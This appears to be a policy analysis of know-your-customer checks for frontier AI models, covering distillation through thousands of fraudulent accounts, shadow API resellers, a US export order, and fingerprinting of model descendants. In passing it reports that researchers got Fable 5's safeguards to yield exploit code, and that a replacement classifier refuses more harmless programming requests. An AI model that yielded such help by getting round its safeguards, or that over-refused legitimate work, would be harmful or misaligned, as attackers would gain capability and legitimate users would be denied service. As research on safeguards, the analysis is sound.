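| Look for harm | Flag risky sales and investigate them before approving them |
| Stop or reduce harm | Restrict certain users or features, and suspend service if necessary |
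| Track results | Check whether a customer has really fixed a problem |
| Report | Publish the serious risks it found and what it did about them |
| Help repair damage | Compensate or otherwise help the people affected, where it shares responsibility |

The OECD includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks among its examples, but only as something for companies to consider. It suggests examining risky sales more closely without burdening the rest, and training sales partners to report warning signs. It recommends ending a relationship only as a last resort, when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or cannot work, or when the harm is too severe. Its advice on minerals similarly warned buyers against abandoning whole regions. This approach is less strict than Anthropic's ownership rule, which does not let a majority-Chinese-owned customer qualify by showing that it is harmless.

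An OECD example shows how much a seller should find out about a buyer. A company sells software that monitors workers and flags those who often complain about their employer. A buyer with a record of fines for breaking up unions uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the software made such abuse likely and the buyer's record was a warning. If a university says it is buying the same software to study productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed in this sense, because nothing about the buyer or its stated purpose suggested abuse. On this view, a developer should check a customer's record, but does not always share the blame when a customer lies.

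The OECD also applies the idea of a chokepoint, which it calls a control point, and names developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, as a possible example. A hospital could take some comfort from its developer's due diligence, as a phone maker does from a smelter's audit. This helps companies looking upstream, but the developer still depends on the hospital for downstream checks on the people using the hospital's system.

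OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, called the OECD's guidance disappointing but useful. It welcomed the attention to consulting people whom AI might harm, but complained that the guidance does not set out the full range of harms or address governments as users who might misuse AI. The complaint about governments is only partly fair. The OECD lists police and intelligence agencies among the kinds of user to consider and tells companies to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest, but it gives developers little help in deciding which police forces to refuse.

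OECD Watch wants campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints. Governments that follow the OECD's standards for multinational companies run offices called National Contact Points, which hear these complaints and try to mediate. The offices cannot fine anyone, so a developer that ignored the guidance would mainly risk embarrassment.

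## Do checks on API customers catch misuse without shutting out legitimate users?

Checks on API customers do not reliably catch misuse without shutting out legitimate users. Chinese AI companies have used fraudulent accounts to send Claude tens of millions of requests, and people a provider excludes can often buy access from a reseller. In the best-documented cases, checks on customers' identity and location failed, and providers caught the misuse later by monitoring what the customers did. Legitimate users have lost access too, most abruptly in June 2026, when a US government order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone.

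### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to the company |
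|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Similar data, and timing that fitted the company's published product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, for less than one per cent.

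Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so none of the three could have honestly passed a check of location and ownership. They used unauthorised resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Their pattern of use exposed them. A single request for expert analysis of some data looks harmless, and many ordinary customers send similar ones. But when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical requests that all exercise the same skill, somebody is probably collecting training material. Anthropic then identified who was behind the accounts from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms.

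Outsiders cannot check these conclusions because only Anthropic has the full records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and lobbies for tighter export controls, so it stands to gain if people believe the accusation. The accusation is more credible because OpenAI, which has been less strict with Chinese customers, later suspended some of them on the same suspicion.

When Anthropic published these findings, it had already tightened its checks on several kinds of account and was sharing warning signs with other AI developers and cloud companies. But a larger campaign began in April. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that people linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a wire story on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately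 respond to a request for comment.

That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Some accounts were no doubt much more active than others, but an employee who reviewed them one at a time might have found little wrong with most of them. A bank has the same difficulty with a customer who splits a large deposit among many accounts, but the bank at least has to see a document for each account.

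The tighter checks may still have helped, since the second campaign might have been larger without them, and Anthropic may have become better at noticing such campaigns. But the checks clearly did not make fraudulent accounts too expensive for a large company. Anthropic asked the government for help, and Osmonbekov (2026) points out that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale.

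### What a reseller's other customers get

Many people who use unauthorised resellers are not trying to copy a model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services, which they call "shadow APIs", in the code behind 187 academic papers. They started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API.

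Most of the researchers who used shadow APIs worked in places such as China, where developers restrict official access. Others may have wanted a lower price or been unable to pay the developer directly. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, and most of these researchers would probably have been harmless customers of the official service. Excluding them gives resellers honest customers, whose fees presumably help sustain the kind of business that people with worse intentions also use.

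Developers can hardly ask the resellers to check those customers. Individuals who do not properly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services, and only one service has a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper.

The customers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three services and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers pointed to a different model. For example, two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers more like those of GLM-4, a small open-weight model that costs far less to run.

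The true share of substitutions is probably lower. In four of the 11 cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tested the same fingerprinting tool on 16 genuine services, and it wrongly flagged five. They had a reason to find fault because they were promoting their own tool, but Zhang and colleagues had tested the tool on only three genuine services.

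Fang and colleagues' method uses facts so obscure that a model can barely recall them. A model may give the same wrong height for a little-known hill every time, while other models give different figures. The researchers collect a few hundred such questions, record the genuine model's answers, and then put the same questions to the reseller's version. In tests where they knew which model was being served, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a seller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine models.

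They then tested 28 models on six resellers' platforms and found that seven were inconsistent with the model the seller claimed to offer. Chance alone should have produced no more than one or two. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, but others were not. The answers from one service sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the real model's on 48 per cent of the questions, whereas the real model's answers differed from its own earlier ones on only 4 per cent.

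Six of the seven were sold as Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than any other model in the audit, so a seller would save most by substituting a cheaper model for it. Resellers' prices support this explanation. Seven platforms offered Opus at both a low and a high price, and the cheap version failed the test on five of them, while the expensive version failed on one. A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why, so it does not prove fraud.

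The consequences can be serious for anyone who relies on the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but averaged 37 per cent through the three shadow APIs. A swapped model may not be the cause, because the fingerprint identified the right model at all three. The three services also did almost equally badly, perhaps because they shared a supplier or because something in the test affected all of them.

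Shadow APIs can also mislead AI safety researchers by making a model look safer than it is. In one test of how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds to attempts to get round its safeguards, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the shadow versions scored about 0.67.

### Selling to a Chinese company's branch in Singapore

Some Chinese companies can get access through their own subsidiaries abroad, without a reseller. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, the sales were legal because the list does not bar companies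 from buying AI services through foreign subsidiaries.

OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told a newspaper. Google also sells in Singapore and Hong Kong, under terms that forbid distillation. Anthropic would refuse these Chinese-owned customers because of who owns them. When it introduced that rule in 2025, an executive estimated that it could cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports.

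Neither policy kept distillers out. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* adds that OpenAI disclosed this after the Financial Times contacted it. Anthropic's stricter rule did not stop the campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba. Staff at other Chinese companies, including the payments firm Ant, were still using Claude in 2026, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026).

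OpenAI's policy makes tracing easier in practice. A subsidiary that signs a contract in its own name gives the provider an address, a payment record and a relationship it would not want to lose. A subsidiary that is banned outright may give up, or it may come back through thousands of accounts in other people's names. But a provider that accepts such customers must prove misuse before it can act, and by then the customer may have collected a useful set of answers. Anthropic can close the account as soon as it learns who owns it.

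Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the Financial Times that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in from. For those models, providers would treat every Chinese company as a risk instead of assessing each one. It is hard to say whether this would reduce distillation, because no provider has published how much distillation it found among customers it had accepted and how much among those it had banned.

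### Caught by their own reports

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that were helping to run propaganda campaigns, one apparently from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI does not offer its services in either country, but its location checks had not kept the groups out, and it found them by looking at their activity.

The Russian group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a research centre that claimed to study the region's relations with India. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operatives also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement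 sided with the Nazis. One such event took place. After a Polish news site reported it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers.

The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI could therefore read descriptions of the campaign, including parts that did not involve AI, and compare them with what had happened. It found that the operatives had taken credit for some events they had not caused. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives' attempt to save work had "helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

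OpenAI has had similar successes before. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a ban on accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed community of experts in Israel. In an earlier Chinese case, OpenAI's investigators saw the same operation producing short posts on X and long articles for Latin American news sites. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said investigators could not have connected the two without seeing how the operation used AI.

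A phone maker has no comparable evidence. To get it, Apple would need the smugglers of Rubaya's coltan to draft their accounts on its computers. But the customers in these cases were careless, and nobody knows how many campaigns OpenAI missed. A group that used ChatGPT only to polish its English would leave investigators much less to work with.

Detection was also slow. The earliest of the Iranian group's articles dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the ban was announced. With propaganda, late detection still does some good, because editors can withdraw the articles and readers can learn who wrote them. At least one outlet has taken down the false authors' pages. Fifteen months would probably have been far too long if the customer had wanted help with a biological weapon.

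### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. The trouble began when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In the researchers' tests, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its Fable and Mythos models. The letter required Anthropic, with immediate effect, to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, including the United States. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that this covered Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens.

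Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic asked only some customers for identity documents, and it accepts some, such as driving licences, that usually do not show nationality. A business customer's registration number does not show which of its employees are foreign.

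| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about others |

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the rule on Mythos 5. It left the rule on Fable 5 in place. For four days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but nobody could use Fable 5, the safer version. This difference is understandable because the government knew who the approved organisations were and they defended important infrastructure.

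The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Customers did not have to prove their nationality.

Anthropic says the danger was small. It repeated the test on other models, including some of its own much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could have got elsewhere. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

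Some critics saw the order as punishment for Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the same administration, called it "cartoonish" to shut out Britain while favouring exports of advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, had less sympathy for Anthropic and thought a company that describes its product as a weapon should expect the government to take that description seriously.

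The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests than the old one, particularly during ordinary programming. Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block probably innocent requests, so that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards gets only fairly harmless help.

The rarer attackers are, the more innocent requests a classifier blocks for each attack it stops. Suppose a million requests a day involve software flaws and 100 of them come from attackers (these numbers are invented). A classifier that stops 95 of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest turns away almost 20,000 innocent requests. If a wider safety margin raises those figures to 99 and 5 per cent, the provider stops four more of the attackers' requests but turns away about 30,000 more innocent ones. That may be worthwhile if one attack could shut down a power grid, but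 it may not be if the attackers could use another model.

Anthropic reduces the burden on legitimate users by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of leaving them unanswered. Opus 4.8 usually gives a decent answer to a programmer who wants to fix a bug, but it might not to a professional security tester. Since October, these testers have been able to apply for vetted access.

### Is answering a question an export?

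Fable 5's weights stayed on the company's or its cloud partners' servers. A Canadian lawyer who asked it to summarise a lease would have received the summary but no part of the model. Whether the US government can call that an export is disputed.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular foreign buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

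Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes the department's two legal grounds for the controls. One is a power to impose temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

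The main objection is that the department itself said, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Cloud companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June 2026. Mayer Brown also argues that Congress would hardly be considering the Remote Access Security Act if the department could already control remote use. This argument is weaker, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

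The government's case is stronger for some answers than for others. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user in Moscow, dangerous code would have crossed a border even though the model had not. Mayer Brown suggests the department may have been mainly concerned with such output. But that would not justify requiring a licence for the lawyer's lease, and the rules on Chinese and Russian military intelligence do not obviously cover every foreigner.

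Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. The department has since lifted the order, so the case may end without a ruling on remote access. Such a ruling would matter for customer checks, because a provider that might need an export licence at a few hours' notice would have to know its customers' nationalities in advance.

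### Was this another boycott?

In both the June shutdown and the boycott of Congolese minerals, companies cut off a large group because they could not easily separate the people they had to exclude from everyone else. Anthropic excluded more people than the order required, since most Americans lost access along with the foreigners.

The two cases have little else in common. Companies could still buy from eastern Congo under Section 1502, though many chose to leave, whereas Anthropic would have broken an order by serving foreigners. Anthropic had a strong reason to win back its customers and worked with the government to do so, but a smelter that could buy ore elsewhere had no such reason to return to the Congo. The region's exports took years to recover, while Anthropic's users waited less than three weeks and could use other models in the meantime.

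Better customer records would have made the shutdown smaller but would not have fixed its cause. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality on 12 June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for US citizens, but the safeguard would still have been faulty. Any American could have used the technique that worried the government, and the people who discovered it worked for an American company.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies is closer to the minerals boycott and to banks' de-risking. Anthropic adopted the ban voluntarily, set no end date, and doesn't have to find out which subsidiaries are harmless. Its reasons are partly different, because it also fears that the Chinese government could force a harmless subsidiary to cooperate, and checking the subsidiary's own conduct would not remove that risk.

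Some excluded companies will go to resellers, and others to competitors. Lo (2026) argues in an opinion column about the June order, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, that cutting off non-Americans advertises China's open models to the rest of the world. Eighteen days were probably too few for many companies to change supplier, but a permanent ban gives them time to do so, and they might also switch for fear of another sudden order. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider can monitor its requests.

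## Can the use of model weights be traced once others hold them?

Developers can trace the use of their weights only where the company running the model keeps records and shares them. Researchers can often tell which model a copy descends from, but this does not reveal who is running it. Nobody can recall publicly downloadable weights. In December 2026, the best downloadable model was only about three months behind closed models.

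### Three ways to hand over weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of their best models' weights because their business depends on it, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Developers that let others hold their weights can place them with a few cloud companies, license them to named customers, or publish them.

| Who holds the weights | Who could check users | Can the developer withdraw access? |
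|---|---|---|
| A few cloud companies under contract | The cloud company, and the developer if the contract lets it see the data | Yes, within hours, if the cloud company cooperates |
| Named customers under licence | Each customer can check its own staff and users; the developer knows only the customer | It can end the licence, but must trust the customer to delete the copy |
| Anyone who downloads them | A company that runs a copy for others can check them; nobody can check people who run their own | No |

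The first arrangement works much like the developer's own API. A cloud company that ignored an instruction to switch a model off would risk being sued and losing a valuable contract.

The second might suit a bank that wants to run a model on its own servers and keep its clients' data there. The developer would know that the bank has the model, but not which employees use it or for what, unless the licence required the bank to keep logs and admit an auditor. The bank's copy could also leak. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a watermarked copy of a model. If a developer gives each customer's copy a different mark, it can work out whose copy leaked, but it cannot get the copy back.

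In the third case, some users can still be identified. Many businesses would rather rent an open-weight model from a hosting company than buy the hardware to run it, and the host can check these customers as any API provider would. But a customer who doesn't want to be checked can choose another host or run the model on their own hardware.

### Licences, download forms and family records

A licence can forbid certain uses or require large users to identify themselves. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report notes that new licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. The developers presumably want payment, but they will also learn who their largest users are.

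Developers may not have known until now which companies used their models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the investigators they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Licences also restrain only users who fear being taken to court. The investigators found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet, where the developers could not check how their models were used.

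Some developers use gated downloads, which require people to fill in a form, and sometimes wait for approval, before getting the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model this way, only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta had a list of the people who first received the model through the form, but no list of the people who later copied it from them.

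Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, also let uploaders record which model they started from. These records form a family tree, but its accuracy depends on uploaders being honest and thorough. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) points out that they may leave out the original model. Commercial products can also hide which model they were built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer recognised it.

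The committee chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. Like the conflict minerals rule, it would help buyers look upstream, but Moonshot could not use it to learn who uses Cursor.

### Recognising a model's descendants

If the records are missing, researchers can use fingerprinting, as they did with resold models, because descendants inherit patterns in the original's answers or weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for shared mistakes. It selects, from 3,000 multiple-choice questions, 40 on which the original model usually picks the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model usually does not. It then puts these questions to the suspect model and counts the matching mistakes. In one example, a descendant agreed with the original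 on 39 of the 40 questions and an unrelated model on 10.

The researchers tested Stemma on 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled ones. They set the cutoff so that Stemma wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. It found 87.8 per cent of related pairs, while four rival methods found 7 to 19 per cent. Much of that gap came from the format of the questions. When the researchers sent every model plain text instead of using some models' chat format, the best rival found 82 per cent and Stemma found 90 per cent.

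Stemma may be worse with distilled models than its overall score of 87.8 per cent suggests. It found 86 of the 98 related pairs, and 12 of the 98 involved a distilled model, so it could have missed every one of those 12 and still got the same score. The test also included only 14 pairs with merged models.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower detection rate than Stemma's. Its method compares how models' answers change when the question contains typing errors. On a different set of models, it found 40 per cent of descendants, again with 1 per cent false alarms. The paper cites 63 per cent for a method that inspects a model's internals, which an investigator cannot do if the suspect model is available only through an API. Stemma's higher score probably isn't due to an easier test, because ZeroPrint, a rival method included in both comparisons, found 19 per cent of related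 pairs in Stemma's but 32 to 37 per cent in SetPrint's.

Distillation makes tracing harder because a distilled model derives from both the base model whose weights it started from and the teacher model whose answers it learned from. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base of each of five models that had learned from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first in one case and second, behind a close relative, in the other four. Their method is therefore better at identifying a model's family than its exact base.

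*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares sentence structure to identify a model's teacher. The method correctly named DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 models that other people had developed from two distilled ones. On everyday conversation prompts, rival methods identified the teacher of between none and four. However, R1 was the right answer for all 12, and although the method also cleared two models that had not learned from R1, two are too few to show how often it would name the wrong teacher.

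A developer can also plant a mark. *TextSeal* (2026) and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) both report that a watermark in a model's text carries over to a student model trained on that text, though false alarms in *WoE Wrote It?* were slightly above the 1 per cent target. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most marks planted in the weights survived later fine-tuning. A developer has to plant such marks before it releases the model, so they don't help trace unmarked copies already in circulation.

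Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem in a large collection. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models on a website descend from the one an investigator is tracing (these numbers are invented). At Stemma's rates, the investigator would find 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for reading the weights directly, lists accidental matches and merged models among the problems that need more study. Stemma's tests also assume that nobody adapts a model to escape detection. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using their scores as the only basis for enforcement. Investigators can reasonably use such a score to decide which company to ask for its training records.

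### Finding the model but not the user

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese tool for testing computer defences, which ran on a DeepSeek model. Knowing the model hardly narrows the search, because anyone could have downloaded it. The police would have to find the attacker by the usual methods, such as tracing the servers used or the money taken.

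Identifying a model helps identify a person only if somebody has a matching record. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes one way to connect a model to such a record. A provider searches its API logs for the questions that a suspected copier asked, and an auditor then tests whether the copier's published model shows signs of training on the answers. A provider could use this to link a group of fraudulent accounts to a rival's product, but only if it still had the logs. OpenAI's default retention period of 30 days may well be too short, because a rival needs time to train and publish a model.

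### Are open weights like gold?

Of the conflict minerals, gold is the most like open weights because it is easy to hide and to mix. Weights fit on a large hard disk, and a developer can merge several models into one. Armed groups also turned to gold when tin, tantalum and tungsten brought in less money. People who cannot or will not pass an API provider's checks might similarly turn to open weights.

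An altered model often keeps its fingerprint, whereas melting gold destroys the evidence of where it came from. An investigator may therefore have a better chance of finding the origin of a renamed model than of a gold bar. But the model is harder to recover, because seizing one copy leaves all the others in use, while a seized gold bar stays off the market.

The motives also differ, since armed groups wanted gold for the income, while most companies that download a model want to use it to answer customers' questions or check documents.

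### Why American companies choose Chinese models

The House investigation shows how far ordinary businesses have adopted open weights. IANS reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one would take about six months.

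The committees chose to investigate these three companies, so the cases do not show how common such use is. Sales figures would not show it either, because a free download is not a sale. The chairmen conclude that much of this use is hard to track.

Thomson Reuters offers clearer evidence of displacement, because it moved work from a closed model to an open one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company built a model on Qwen for document-review tasks previously run on Claude. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer argued that companies can get good results at lower cost by specialising an open model.

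Price and flexibility explain these decisions better than access checks do. None of these American companies was barred from the leading closed models, and showing a registration number is a small burden for businesses of their size. The chairmen found that companies adopt the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen as "fast and cheap" in October 2025 (The Wire China, 2025), eight months before the June 2026 shutdown showed that access to a closed model could end overnight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model's price at 60 per cent of the leading closed model's, a difference that would attract customers even without access checks.

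This evidence covers only legitimate companies. It leaves out any fraudsters who choose open weights to avoid checks, because they would not tell a congressional committee that they do so. The trade in unauthorised API access shows that some people whom developers exclude still prefer closed models. Nobody has measured how many of the others turn to open weights.

### How much time a closed model buys

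Checks on API customers can keep a dangerous ability from excluded users only until an open-weight model has it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures that delay on a general index of ability by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

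Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and related skills, which matter more here than general ability. The undated post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private results may be more accurate.

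The committee chairmen warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that was too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to Barry's six or seven, so the two accounts largely agree. A head start of that length gives defenders time to find and fix many weaknesses in software. It is much less useful against biological weapons, where defenders may need years to develop a vaccine or stockpile protective equipment.

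### Removing a skill before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so the surest time to act is before publication. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about one-sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far more capable at hacking than the previous one.

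Moonshot first offered the model through its own apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then. Such a delay could still be useful if outside testers had full access during it, because the developer could cancel the release if the testers found something alarming.

Leaving knowledge out of a model is probably harder to undo than training the model to refuse. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Someone who wanted to restore missing knowledge would also have to find suitable training material. But Moonshot has to give everyone the same weights, so leaving knowledge out affects a hospital's security team as much as a criminal. Anthropic can give a vetted team a stronger version through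 its API.

Governments could also decide which models developers may publish. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to let developers release basic models freely, review the security of frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. Such a policy would limit the spread of Chinese weights more than any check an American company could make on its customers.

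### What people gain from open weights

Restricting publication would also take away benefits. Researchers can examine a downloaded model's internals and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. All 56 models in Stemma's test were public, so other researchers can check its results.

Open weights also give small companies a way to compete with the large developers. Fortune reports that Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and announced that the model did better than leading American systems. Harvey has an interest in praising its own product, but it did not need to train a frontier model from scratch.

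Privacy is another advantage. The committee chairmen accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. For the same reason, a hospital in Germany might prefer to run a model on its own computers rather than use an American API.

People outside the United States have another reason to want their own copy, because an order like the one in June cannot switch off a model that a company in Canada already runs itself. Relying on Chinese developers for the next version is also risky. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

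Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of people who could not have rented the models they needed. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal. Neither use needs a frontier model, so a government could restrict the release of the most dangerous weights without preventing either.

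## What would a workable due diligence scheme for frontier models look like?

A workable scheme would closely check only the few customers who want a model's most dangerous abilities. The law would have to require every developer that sells those abilities to do these checks, because a seller that skips voluntary checks can charge less, as happens in DNA synthesis. The scheme could cover only models that stay on a developer's or cloud company's servers, since nobody can check people who run downloaded weights themselves.

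| Choice | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers a check | A request for a listed high-risk ability, or a pattern of use that suggests fraud or distillation |
| Who checks | Whoever sells to the customer directly, while the developer answers for the result |
| What they check | Identity, owners, purpose and authority at the start, and actual use afterwards |
| Who sees the records | Software by default, staff after a specific warning, and police with legal authority |
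| What happens on failure | The customer loses the high-risk ability, usually keeps ordinary access, gets a reason and can appeal |

### Why not check everyone?

Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of customers who intend serious misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (these numbers are invented). A developer could run it on all its customers or only on those who request access to a high-risk ability.

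| | All customers | Applicants for a high-risk ability |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Bad customers among them | 100 | 50 |
| Bad customers flagged | 95 | About 48 |
| Good customers flagged | 9,999 | About 50 |
| Chance that a flagged customer is bad | About 1% | About 49% |

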